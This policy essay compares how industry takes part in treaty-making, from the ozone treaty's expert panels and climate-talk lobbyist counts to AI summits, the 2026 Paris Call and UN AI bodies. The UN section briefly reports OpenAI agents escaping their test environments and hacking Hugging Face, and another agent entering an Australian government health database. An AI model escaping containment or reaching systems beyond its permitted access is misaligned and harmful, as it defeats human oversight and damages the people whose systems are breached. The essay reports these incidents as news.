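Telecom companies want the standards they help to write, while companies that make refrigerant gases, oil or plastic often face a treaty meant to shrink their sales. Environmental negotiators have dealt with these companies in two different ways. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, company engineers sit on technical committees that answer governments' questions, but only governments make the decisions. At the UN talks on climate change and plastics, companies attend as observers or as members of national delegations, with few special rules.

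### Why CFC makers changed sides

The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the science and opposed controls for years. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986. Replacement gases cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs stayed legal. American producers also feared that the United States would restrict them alone.

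The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Article 6 required governments to review the rules at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Governments can then speed up the phase-out of any gas the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds every party without another ratification. If the experts find that factories can switch sooner, a faster schedule can become law within a year or two.

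### How the technology panel works

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) supplies most of this advice. Its rules are in the UN Environment Programme's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*. Governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members, and the Meeting of the Parties, the protocol's equivalent of a COP, appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half should come from developing countries.

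The panel's technical options committees have about 20 members each and specialise in subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Each committee's co-chairs appoint its other members, in consultation with the panel and the government of the nominee's country. The co-chairs may also suggest people for governments to nominate, and the panel publishes a list of the expertise it lacks.

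Panel members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. They may not represent a party to the treaty while they serve, but they can keep their jobs. One co-chair worked full time for the US Environmental Protection Agency. UNEP also publishes the declaration of a senior manager at AGC, a Tokyo company that makes several families of refrigerant gas.

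Every year, members must disclose their jobs, consultancies, patents, shares and paid research in the field, along with similar interests of their partners and dependants. They must also disclose who pays for their participation, and report any important change within 30 days. Members may withhold commercial secrets, but they must say so and stay out of all work on the topic. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest.

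Suppose governments want to know whether makers of small air conditioners could switch to a gas that warms the climate less. The Meeting of the Parties asks the panel, which passes the question to the refrigeration committee. One committee member is a manager at a company that sells one of the candidate gases, and he declares this interest. The co-chairs can bar him from the comparison, or let him join the discussion but not the decision. Either way, the committee can still ask him how the gas behaves in a compressor.

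The committee writes its report by consensus and must include any minority view. The panel can add comments but can change the report only to fix errors, and only if the committee's co-chairs agree. Delegates usually question the authors at a mid-year working group, and the Meeting of the Parties decides a few months later. The panel may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans. In 2022, for example, governments asked it to estimate how much money developing countries would need for 2024 to 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks. Governments then negotiated the sum themselves and settled on $965 million.

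The rules have some weak points. The panel can exclude one of its members from a subject only by a three-quarters vote, so a few colleagues could block an exclusion. The rules generally cover only current interests, whereas the tobacco treaty's declaration form covers the past five years. Observers may not attend meetings and drafts stay private, so outsiders cannot see how a committee reached its wording. But they can submit evidence, and the co-chairs must answer public comments on finished reports.

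### What the engineers knew

Governments needed to know how soon each use of CFCs could end, and the answers varied widely. In 1989 the first technology assessment concluded that the world could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. The next year governments agreed to end them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. They kept an exemption for "essential" uses, which had to have no acceptable alternative and be either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society.

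| Use | Main replacements | When developed countries switched |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning circuit boards | water-based cleaners, or solder that needs no cleaning | by the mid-1990s |
| Air conditioning in new cars | HFC-134a, a gas without chlorine | by the mid-1990s |
| Fire extinguishers using halons, which are related gases | other agents, and recycled halon for the hardest cases | new halon production mostly ended in 1994 |
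| Asthma inhalers | HFC propellants and dry powders | gradually, under exemptions that lasted well into the 2000s |

Companies that sold CFCs had reason to exaggerate the difficulty of replacing them, and companies that sold substitutes had reason to understate it. Electronics firms, for example, had treated one CFC solvent as close to indispensable for cleaning circuit boards. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner based on terpenes, chemicals found in orange peel. After that, anyone who told a committee that no substitute existed had to explain why AT&T was wrong. Committee members from companies that used CFCs could also catch suppliers that oversold their products, because those companies had to make the replacements work.

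Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit for the treaty's progress to these assessments. Companies took part partly because their engineers learned about alternatives in the process. In a later decision, the parties credited the panel's independent assessments with helping them reach "well-informed decisions". Their praise may not be impartial, since they had set up the panel, but they also had to rely on its reports.

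Rivalry between companies is a weaker check when all the sellers benefit from the same mistake. The big chemical companies replaced CFCs largely with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a warms the climate well over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer showed that household refrigerators could run on cheap hydrocarbons. Many countries adopted the design, though the United States long restricted it on fire-safety grounds. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, by which time several chemical companies had newer patented gases to sell. This isn't a clear case of capture, because the ozone treaty was not originally meant to protect the climate, but the replacements served the interests of the companies that made them.

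### Methyl bromide

The committee on methyl bromide had a harder time. Farmers inject this gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Because it destroys ozone, developed countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A use counted as critical only if it had no feasible alternative and losing it would significantly disrupt the market. Governments also exempted gas used to kill pests in traded goods during quarantine or before shipment, which now accounts for most of the remaining reported use.

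A growers' group that wanted an exemption applied to its government, which could nominate the use to the protocol. The committee then judged how many tonnes the growers needed, and the Meeting of the Parties decided. The committee's judgment was therefore close to a financial decision. Independent evidence was scarcer than for circuit boards, because an alternative that worked in one field could fail in another with different soil, weather or pesticide laws. Growers also had little to gain from proving they could manage without the gas.

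Governments could not agree on the first exemptions to the methyl bromide phase-out at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held a special one in March 2004. For 2005, when developed countries were supposed to stop using the chemical, governments allowed the United States an amount equal to 35 percent of its 1991 consumption. That was more than the 30 percent limit for developed countries in 2003 and 2004, although part of the American allowance had to come from existing stocks.

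Critics alleged that committee members with ties to fumigant makers or growers were helping to judge exemptions that those industries wanted. Governments seeking exemptions complained that the committee cut their requests without adequate explanation. The parties responded later in 2004 with new procedures for the committee, and in 2006 they added disclosure guidelines for the whole panel. In 2012 they replaced the panel's rules with the current ones to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict of interest, according to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*. The decision cites similar rules at the UN's climate science panel and under a treaty on toxic chemicals. It does not mention methyl bromide, so the dispute was probably one cause among several.

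Better rules for experts could not have prevented the American exemption, because the American government wanted it. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the United States was protecting its strawberry growers' market position. The committee may have had members with conflicts of interest, but the governments chose the final number in public. The American exemption then shrank, and it ended after 2016.

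### Counting lobbyists

Climate talks have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science, but no standing body like the ozone committees to tell delegates, industry by industry, when each use of coal or oil could stop. Companies instead mostly come to the annual COP, either with business associations registered as non-governmental organisations or on national delegations. Governments can also give "party overflow" badges to guests who are not part of the negotiating team. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reports that these badges give access to private negotiating spaces and government-only areas.

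Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups, has counted fossil fuel lobbyists at each COP since 2021. It found 503 that year in Glasgow. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023 it found 2,456, by far the highest total, as Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* reports. The total fell to 1,773 at COP29 in Baku and to about 1,600 at COP30 in Belém in 2025. Because the Belém conference was smaller, the lobbyists' share still rose 12 percent to a record one in 25 participants, which the coalition stressed in its announcement, *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025). About 599 of the lobbyists in Belém held overflow badges, and 164 held government badges.

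*KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025), by Kick Big Polluters Out, explains how the group identifies fossil fuel lobbyists. Researchers go through the official provisional list of participants line by line, use a script to flag people they have identified before, and have fact-checkers review the results. They count a participant as a lobbyist if they can "reasonably" assume that the person's organisation or delegation wants to influence policy for the fossil fuel industry. That covers companies with significant business in fossil fuels, including those that sell electricity made from them, and trade associations with fossil fuel companies among their members or leaders.

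This method can count too many people. It treats anyone who accepts a badge from a listed trade association as a lobbyist, even if they work for a solar company. In 2025 the International Emissions Trading Association, which promotes carbon markets, brought 60 people, only some of whom worked for ExxonMobil, BP or TotalEnergies. The researchers also cannot see what any individual does at the conference.

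The count also misses people because it relies on what participants disclose and leaves out most banks, law firms and consultancies, even those with oil company clients. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* found that 54 percent of people in national delegations gave no type of affiliation or chose a vague one such as "Guest". Russia, Mexico, South Africa and Tanzania gave no affiliation type for their party badge holders. The campaigners call their total conservative. Given these gaps, it probably does understate the number of people with fossil fuel ties, though not necessarily the number who came to lobby.

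For COP31 in Antalya, the Kick Big Polluters Out coalition changed its method. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) counted only groups that the think tank InfluenceMap had scored as obstructing climate policy or badly out of line with it. It found 103 such groups, including 60 from the fossil fuel industry and three big technology companies. The groups brought about 500 people, of whom 222 had overflow badges and 31 sat on official negotiating delegations. The coalition compared this total with the delegations of vulnerable countries such as Niger, which it said was outnumbered 25 to 1. Because the method changed, the drop from the previous year's 1,600 does not show that lobbying fell.

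A few comparisons are valid because researchers counted the same thing in both years. The emissions trading association's delegation fell from 60 to 29. Sabido, a campaigner who works on the European figures, reports that France cut its fossil fuel guests from 22 to 17, while Italy increased its guests from 12 to 50. The European Commission brought no fossil fuel guests for the third year in a row, but this had limited effect because member states run their own delegations. At COP30, Transparency International's *COP Talks* found 63 people with fossil fuel links in nine of those delegations, mostly from utilities, finance and infrastructure firms rather than oil companies.

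Governments agreed in 2022 to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution. Plastic is made mainly from oil and gas, and the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a campaign group, counted at least 234 fossil fuel and chemical industry lobbyists at the August 2025 session in Geneva, up from 220 at the previous session in Busan. Nineteen of the Geneva lobbyists were on national delegations, including those of Egypt, China and Iran. CIEL also worked from the official list of participants, so its figures have the same main limits as the climate counts.

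### What participants must disclose

Since COP28, the secretariat of the UNFCCC, the UN's 1992 climate treaty, has asked participants to state their affiliations. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* sets out the questions it added for COP30. Observers must now choose their type of home organisation from a list, and they can also name who is paying for their participation and declare that it is in line with the aims of the climate treaties.

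The last two questions are optional, but the secretariat publishes each refusal to answer in the list of participants. A journalist can therefore ask an oil company why it would not endorse the Paris Agreement's goals. A company can also tick the box, since nobody checks whether its business matches the declaration.

The new questions at climate talks do not apply to people on government badges. The tobacco treaty has a similar gap, but the gap matters more at climate talks, where company staff can legally attend as a government's guests. Gilliver (2026) notes in *Who gets a seat at the table?* that the secretariat doesn't control whom governments bring.

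Governments have been slow to accept limits on their own delegations. At the June 2026 talks in Bonn, the Arab Group, the African Group and China opposed even encouraging countries to register no more than 500 overflow delegates each, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). Others preferred to ask for "moderation". That week Brazil, which had presided over COP30, held a dialogue on transparency and integrity with non-governmental groups. Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026) calls it the first such open dialogue in thirty years of climate talks. The campaigners asked governments to extend the disclosure rules for observers to people with party and overflow badges, and to make those rules mandatory. The main conclusions governments adopted on how the meetings are run include no rule on conflicts of interest.

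### Would a tobacco-style firewall work?

Many campaigners want to go further and keep fossil fuel companies out, as the tobacco treaty keeps out cigarette makers. They argue that oil companies have an interest in delay, and that declaring this interest does not remove it. Kick Big Polluters Out says that countries with over 70 percent of the world's population have asked for conflicts of interest to be addressed. That is a weaker request than a ban, and those governments may have different remedies in mind.

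Business groups reply that energy and chemical companies will have to carry out any agreement. Utilities must build power lines and close coal plants, and oil companies must stop methane leaks from their wells. Durkee grants that taking part can make companies more willing to accept rules. At COP28, 50 oil and gas companies that produced over 40 percent of the world's oil pledged to nearly eliminate methane leaks from production by 2030. Their pledge left out the much larger emissions from burning the fuel they sell.

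Needing companies' help is a good reason for governments to consult them, but it doesn't show that companies need access to government-only sessions. The ozone treaty depended just as heavily on chemical companies, and governments still did the bargaining themselves.

That arrangement may be hard to copy, because oil companies stand to lose more than CFC makers did. DuPont could sell the gases that replaced CFCs. Most oil companies earn far more from oil than they could expect to earn from wind farms, so they have less reason to tell a committee that the world can do without oil. Makers of batteries, turbines and heat pumps do have a reason to say so. A panel that included them could report when steelworks or lorries could switch fuels, and they would be well placed to contradict oil companies' estimates.

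A firewall would also be harder to define than for tobacco. The campaigners' 2025 definition covers utilities that burn gas and also build solar farms. A narrower ban, limited to companies whose main business is extracting fossil fuels, would be easier to defend. But state-owned companies produce roughly half of the world's oil, and their governments would still take part in the talks. Because climate talks work by consensus, those governments could also block the rule. A government that wants to act now can refuse to bring lobbyists itself, as the European Commission did.

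### What the counts can show

The lobbyist counts show that hundreds of people with fossil fuel ties can get into the rooms where governments talk, often as a government's own guests, but they are poor evidence of influence on the text. COP28 had the most lobbyists, and its president, Sultan Al Jaber, ran the United Arab Emirates' state oil company, yet it was the first COP to call on countries to transition away from fossil fuels. COP30 had fewer lobbyists, but its decisions included no reference to a fossil fuel transition, although many delegations had asked for one.

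Governments' own positions explain more of these outcomes than companies' attendance does. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Arab Group, Russia and the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc refused to single out fossil fuels in talks on helping workers and communities through the transition. Several of these governments depend on oil income and would probably take the same position if no companies attended. At the plastics treaty session in Geneva, about 100 countries wanted limits on production. Oil and petrochemical producers such as Saudi Arabia opposed them, as did the United States, and the session ended without a treaty.

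Companies may still have helped form those positions. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations* summarises a study based on 39 interviews with negotiators, observers and researchers, and visits to two rounds of talks. It concludes that the industry influenced both governments at home and the wording in the negotiating rooms, and that it helped embed the founding rules that let single countries block progress. Interviews can show how lobbying works, which a count cannot, but interviewees may overrate the lobbying they saw.

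During COP28, journalists obtained a letter in which the head of OPEC, a group of oil-exporting governments, urged its members to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions. The final text named fossil fuels anyway, but it also accepted a role for "transitional fuels", which many delegates took to mean gas. Because OPEC represents governments, a ban on company lobbyists would not have stopped the letter.

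## How do AI companies take part in summits and UN talks today?

Governments are not yet negotiating a treaty on frontier AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI and human rights, with business groups among the observers. But the convention leaves each party some choice over how to apply it to private companies. AI companies therefore meet governments mostly at summits, which end in declarations, and at the UN, which so far has mainly hosted discussion. In Europe they also help draft the technical standards that support a binding law.

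### From guests to signatories

Companies attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, as guests. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, but no company did. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before release.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed a document of their own. They promised to publish safety frameworks that state which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit, and no government can enforce the promises.

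France prepared the February 2025 Paris summit through a steering committee and working groups that included both officials and outsiders. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these groups varied in their impact and that access to the main summit was restricted.

India went further for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It set up working groups, accredited events run by outside organisations and let the public in. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the lasting image of the summit was Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives. A French AI safety think tank also criticised the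 declaration, whose seven themes the organisers called chakras, in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

These summits have no secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no procedure for checking whether anyone kept earlier promises. Each host decides who can attend, so a company's role can change from year to year. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

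### The two Paris Calls

Companies and governments signed separate documents in Seoul, but on 9 November 2026 both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments and an AI meeting at that June's G7 summit in Evian, France, as groundwork by policymakers, researchers and companies.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The call stayed open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. It omitted Sakana AI,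 a Japanese developer, and it is unclear whether the company had withdrawn or the Dutch government had left it out by mistake.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people took part in the discussion in person or by video, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also joined, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

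The developers made one fairly concrete promise, to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, a company that doesn't allow outside testing today could argue that it doesn't have to start.

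Elsewhere in the text, all the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with independent evaluation. This promise is firmer but has little effect where national authorities have set no standards. On serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and CeSIA, the think tank that mocked the New Delhi declaration, said it lacked teeth.

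It is hard to tell whether the companies weakened the text, because the drafts are not public, but the published versions contain one small clue to late changes. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version does not. If Canada posted an earlier draft, someone strengthened that sentence near the end. None of the commitments that follow sets up a way to verify anything beyond the evaluations.

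Macron had used the same format in 2018 for the Paris Call for Trust and Stability in Cyberspace, a set of principles such as protecting infrastructure and elections from cyberattacks. By 2022, 81 countries, 706 companies and private organisations, and 390 civil society groups supported it. The United States joined only in 2021, so this year's absentees could still sign the AI call.

The main criticism of the 2018 call was that companies were running the working groups after the signing. *When Corporate Interests and International Cyber Agreements Collide*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, made this objection. Microsoft and the Finnish security firm F-Secure chaired the group on international norms together with a University of Florence research centre, which the essay likened to putting Boeing in charge of the nuclear arms talks between the United States and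 the Soviet Union. It called for officials with technical expertise to do the negotiating, rather than "people with equity shares to protect". But it also dismissed the ITU as moribund because governments run it, so it objected more to companies leading the process than to their taking part.

The conflict of interest is greater in the AI call because several clauses of the 2026 text restrict the companies that signed it, whereas much of the 2018 text concerned attacks by states and criminals. However, journalists and regulators can hold the companies to the promises they made in their own names. The next stage, in which "policy makers, researchers and developers" are to write a common framework for evaluating frontier models, carries more risk. If developers end up chairing that work, the 2018 objection will apply more strongly.

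### At the United Nations

James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired the advisory body on AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Its first members included staff from Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024 the body proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *Governing AI Together* (Global Network Initiative, 2026), by the organisers of a side event, puts attendance at about 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Industry could take part alongside campaigners and academics, but companies had little text to influence because the meeting ended with an 18-page summary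 by its two co-chairs. That may change at the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the co-chairs should work towards "common understandings" (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

Campaigners in climate talks complain that too many company staff attend, but at the UN's AI talks the complaint has been that too few do. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both new bodies, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies call for governments to act together but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways". Some companies do join bodies that are friendlier to them, such as the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which was launched the same month and includes people from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its more than 40 founding members. At its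 first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, which are easier subjects for a developer than limits on releasing models.

The scientific panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly's resolution requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same country or affiliation. It bars UN employees but not company employees, and it has no equivalent of the ozone panel's detailed rules on when a member must step aside. The panel has still covered subjects that embarrass developers. In September 2026, it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

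Executives had their most prominent role on 23 September, when France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a briefing on frontier AI. The Council may invite anyone it considers competent to give it information, so the speakers had no more formal standing than witnesses at a hearing. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The same day, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

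The third executive to speak was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which was hit by the July attack. He gave the Council a view from outside the largest laboratories, though he too runs an AI business.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were unmoved. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs and "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models. Other governments were more willing to act. Two days earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Britain said it would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency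 in 2027. The United States and China did reach a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) treats as separate from the UN track.

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two days later, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union said the draft prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. None of the reported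 objections concerned companies. Canada and Norway had both signed the Paris Call that month, so voting against this draft did not necessarily mean opposing international rules.

### What the companies want

Five American developers have published plans for how governments should regulate them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the plans, most of which are addressed to the US government. Microsoft's plan dates from 2023 and may not reflect its current view.

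| Company | Checks on new models | Could the government stop a release? | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Wants a global standards body that can slow or pause releases, and suggests a treaty with China; signed the Paris Call |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre becomes the main testing body | Not addressed | Altman asked the Security Council for safeguards; signed the Paris Call |
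| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | No general power to block | Did not sign the Paris Call |
| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses powerful models and the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence | Signed the Paris Call |
| Meta | Developers share partly trained models and technical staff with the US government | No, and no review before release | Makes no proposal; did not sign the Paris Call |

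Anthropic and Meta are furthest apart. Amodei argued in September that developers should "pace the frontier", meaning slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. He envisions a treaty, similar to the Cold War nuclear arms agreements, that would slow AI systems that improve themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have backed pacing but have not worked out the details.

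The plans also differ on who would assess developers. Anthropic's plan would assign outside assessors at random, so that a developer could not pick a lenient one. Google's would use established audit firms, which at first would mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Such a check would not catch a company whose procedures were too weak.

A company that asks for regulation may still gain from it. Expensive tests and licences burden a large developer less than a small one, much as the drug-approval standards in Berman's example burdened makers of generic medicines. Pielemeier and colleagues link to a critique by one competitor, Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. The possible gain gives governments a reason to examine how each proposal affects competition, but it doesn't show that the large companies' warnings are insincere.

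The split also complicates Moritz Schramm's idea that companies vote by proxy through their home states. All five developers are American, but the US government's refusal of international controls matches Meta's position and contradicts Anthropic's. The government has preferred voluntary promises. At the end of September, AI companies signed what Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) called a "moral" agreement to police themselves.

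Seven businesses that use AI, including JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, Pfizer and United Airlines, launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November to gain more say in AI policy. John Bailey, an adviser to the group, told Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*, that developers must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that rely on their models. He also worried about what happens when someone abruptly switches off a model that runs part of a critical system. The Paris Call commits developers to build shutdown mechanisms, but its passage on alerts also leaves out these businesses, mentioning governments and AI companies but not their customers.

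The council is targeting Washington first, but its members could be useful in international talks too. In the ozone treaty's committees, companies that bought chemicals could contradict the companies that sold them. A bank or an airline knows how often an AI model fails in daily use. It would also have reason to oppose a strict rule that interrupted a service it had paid for.

### Writing Europe's AI standards

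Company staff have more direct influence over European standards than over any summit declaration. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, regulators presume that a system that follows it complies with the matching part of the law.

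National standards bodies send the committee's experts, many of whom work for companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the members came from companies or consultancies. This again creates a risk of information capture, because the national bodies that take the final decision vote on a text that company engineers helped to write. Delay can also help companies. The committee's work ran late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until supporting standards were available.

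For general-purpose models, independent experts drafted a code of practice with contributions from industry and many other groups. Critics argued that the drafters weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Because the drafts were public, outsiders can check that claim line by line, which they cannot do for the Paris Call. But a change that companies wanted may also have had other supporters. Meta refused to sign the final version, so the code did not give every company what it wanted.

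### What 249 instances of influence can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to document corporate influence on AI rules. It lists 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and exaggerating what a technology can do, and documents 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The first 25 articles came from stories the researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods: the Bletchley summit and the final talks on the EU's AI Act, the Seoul summit, and the 2025 Paris summit. A search returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed by outlet, headline and relevance to 181 articles before sampling. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they discussed every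 disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because both depend on what journalists and readers found worth reporting or sharing. A private meeting that nobody leaked would not appear in either set. Reuters articles contained about three mechanisms each around the 2025 Paris summit, up from two in the earlier periods. Companies may have been pushing harder, or reporters may have been paying more attention.

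The study also counts more things as capture than the bending of a rule away from its aim. Some of its most common entries concern companies that allegedly ignored or misread existing law, for example on copyright or privacy. Such companies may have broken a rule without changing it. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether any mechanism affected a regulation. The study is most useful as a catalogue of methods and arguments. Coders found arguments used to justify capture in 49 articles, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

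One of its examples, easily checked against the public record, is Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. He became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral AI, which later signed the Paris Call with the French president present. A declaration of interest would disclose this sort of tie, but none of the published versions of the call includes such declarations. The tie doesn't show that he influenced the call.

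### Who gets heard

Civil society groups now receive more invitations to AI summits than they did in 2023. Hickok and colleagues call the result a "participation paradox" because these groups speak on panels but remain largely shut out of setting the agenda and making decisions. Participants at the Geneva side event made a similar complaint in July, saying they could not tell how their contributions had affected the outcome. Of the 180 people there, 70 came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry.

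These views come from people who want a larger role, and were gathered partly by organisations that campaign for one. But the Global Network Initiative brings technology companies together with human rights groups, so it is not simply hostile to business. Its complaint is specific enough that a host could answer it by publishing what each group proposed and what happened to the proposal.

Companies may not shape the summit texts as much as their prominence suggests. Executives stood beside Modi in New Delhi, but the declaration there was not binding. Their advantage is that only they have the models, test results and records of what went wrong that governments need. Oweke also points to the gap in expertise between developers and the officials meant to supervise them. In Stokel-Walker's report, Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, argues that only a few AI companies and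 their host governments can slow AI development.

That is a strong argument for questioning the companies in public and demanding their data, but a weaker one for letting them write the rules. Some executives seem to accept this. After hearing Amodei and Altman in September, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said they were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them".

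## Which of these arrangements would suit talks on frontier AI?

Governments that open talks on frontier AI will have to decide what the companies may do in them. The table compares eight earlier arrangements with what AI companies do today.

| Talks or body | Role of companies | Who decides | Disclosure | Knowledge that came through | Signs of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control | Shut out after one public hearing | Governments | Observers must declare ties; state delegates need not | Little directly; ministries rely on reporting duties and their own laboratories | Few in the text; heavy lobbying at home |
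| Chemical weapons | Advisers and hosts of trial inspections | Governments | Companies declare chemicals; the public sees little | How to inspect a plant without taking its secrets | Some exemptions; weak routine inspections |
| Biological weapons protocol | Consulted late, mostly in Washington | Governments, by consensus | The draft spared confidential data | Trial visits showed that hosts could protect secrets | Draft banned samples and left out most drug plants |
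| Internet names (ICANN) | Vote on policy | A mixed council and board | Statements of interest; lawyers may withhold clients' names | Daily experience of running the system | End of the .org price cap |
| Radio and telecoms (ITU) | Draft standards; join national delegations | Governments | Partial; some conference texts stay restricted | Studies of interference | Loose protection for weather satellites |
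| Mobile standards (3GPP) | Write the standards and vote on them | Companies | Public documents; unchecked patent claims | Complete working designs | Patents timed to meetings |
| Ozone layer | Engineers sit on expert panels as individuals | Governments | Yearly published declarations | When each use of a gas could end | Methyl bromide exemptions; HFCs as substitutes |
| Climate and plastics | Observers and governments' guests | Governments, by consensus | Thin for observers, thinner for guests | Uneven, with no standing technical panel | Many lobbyists; effect on texts hard to prove |
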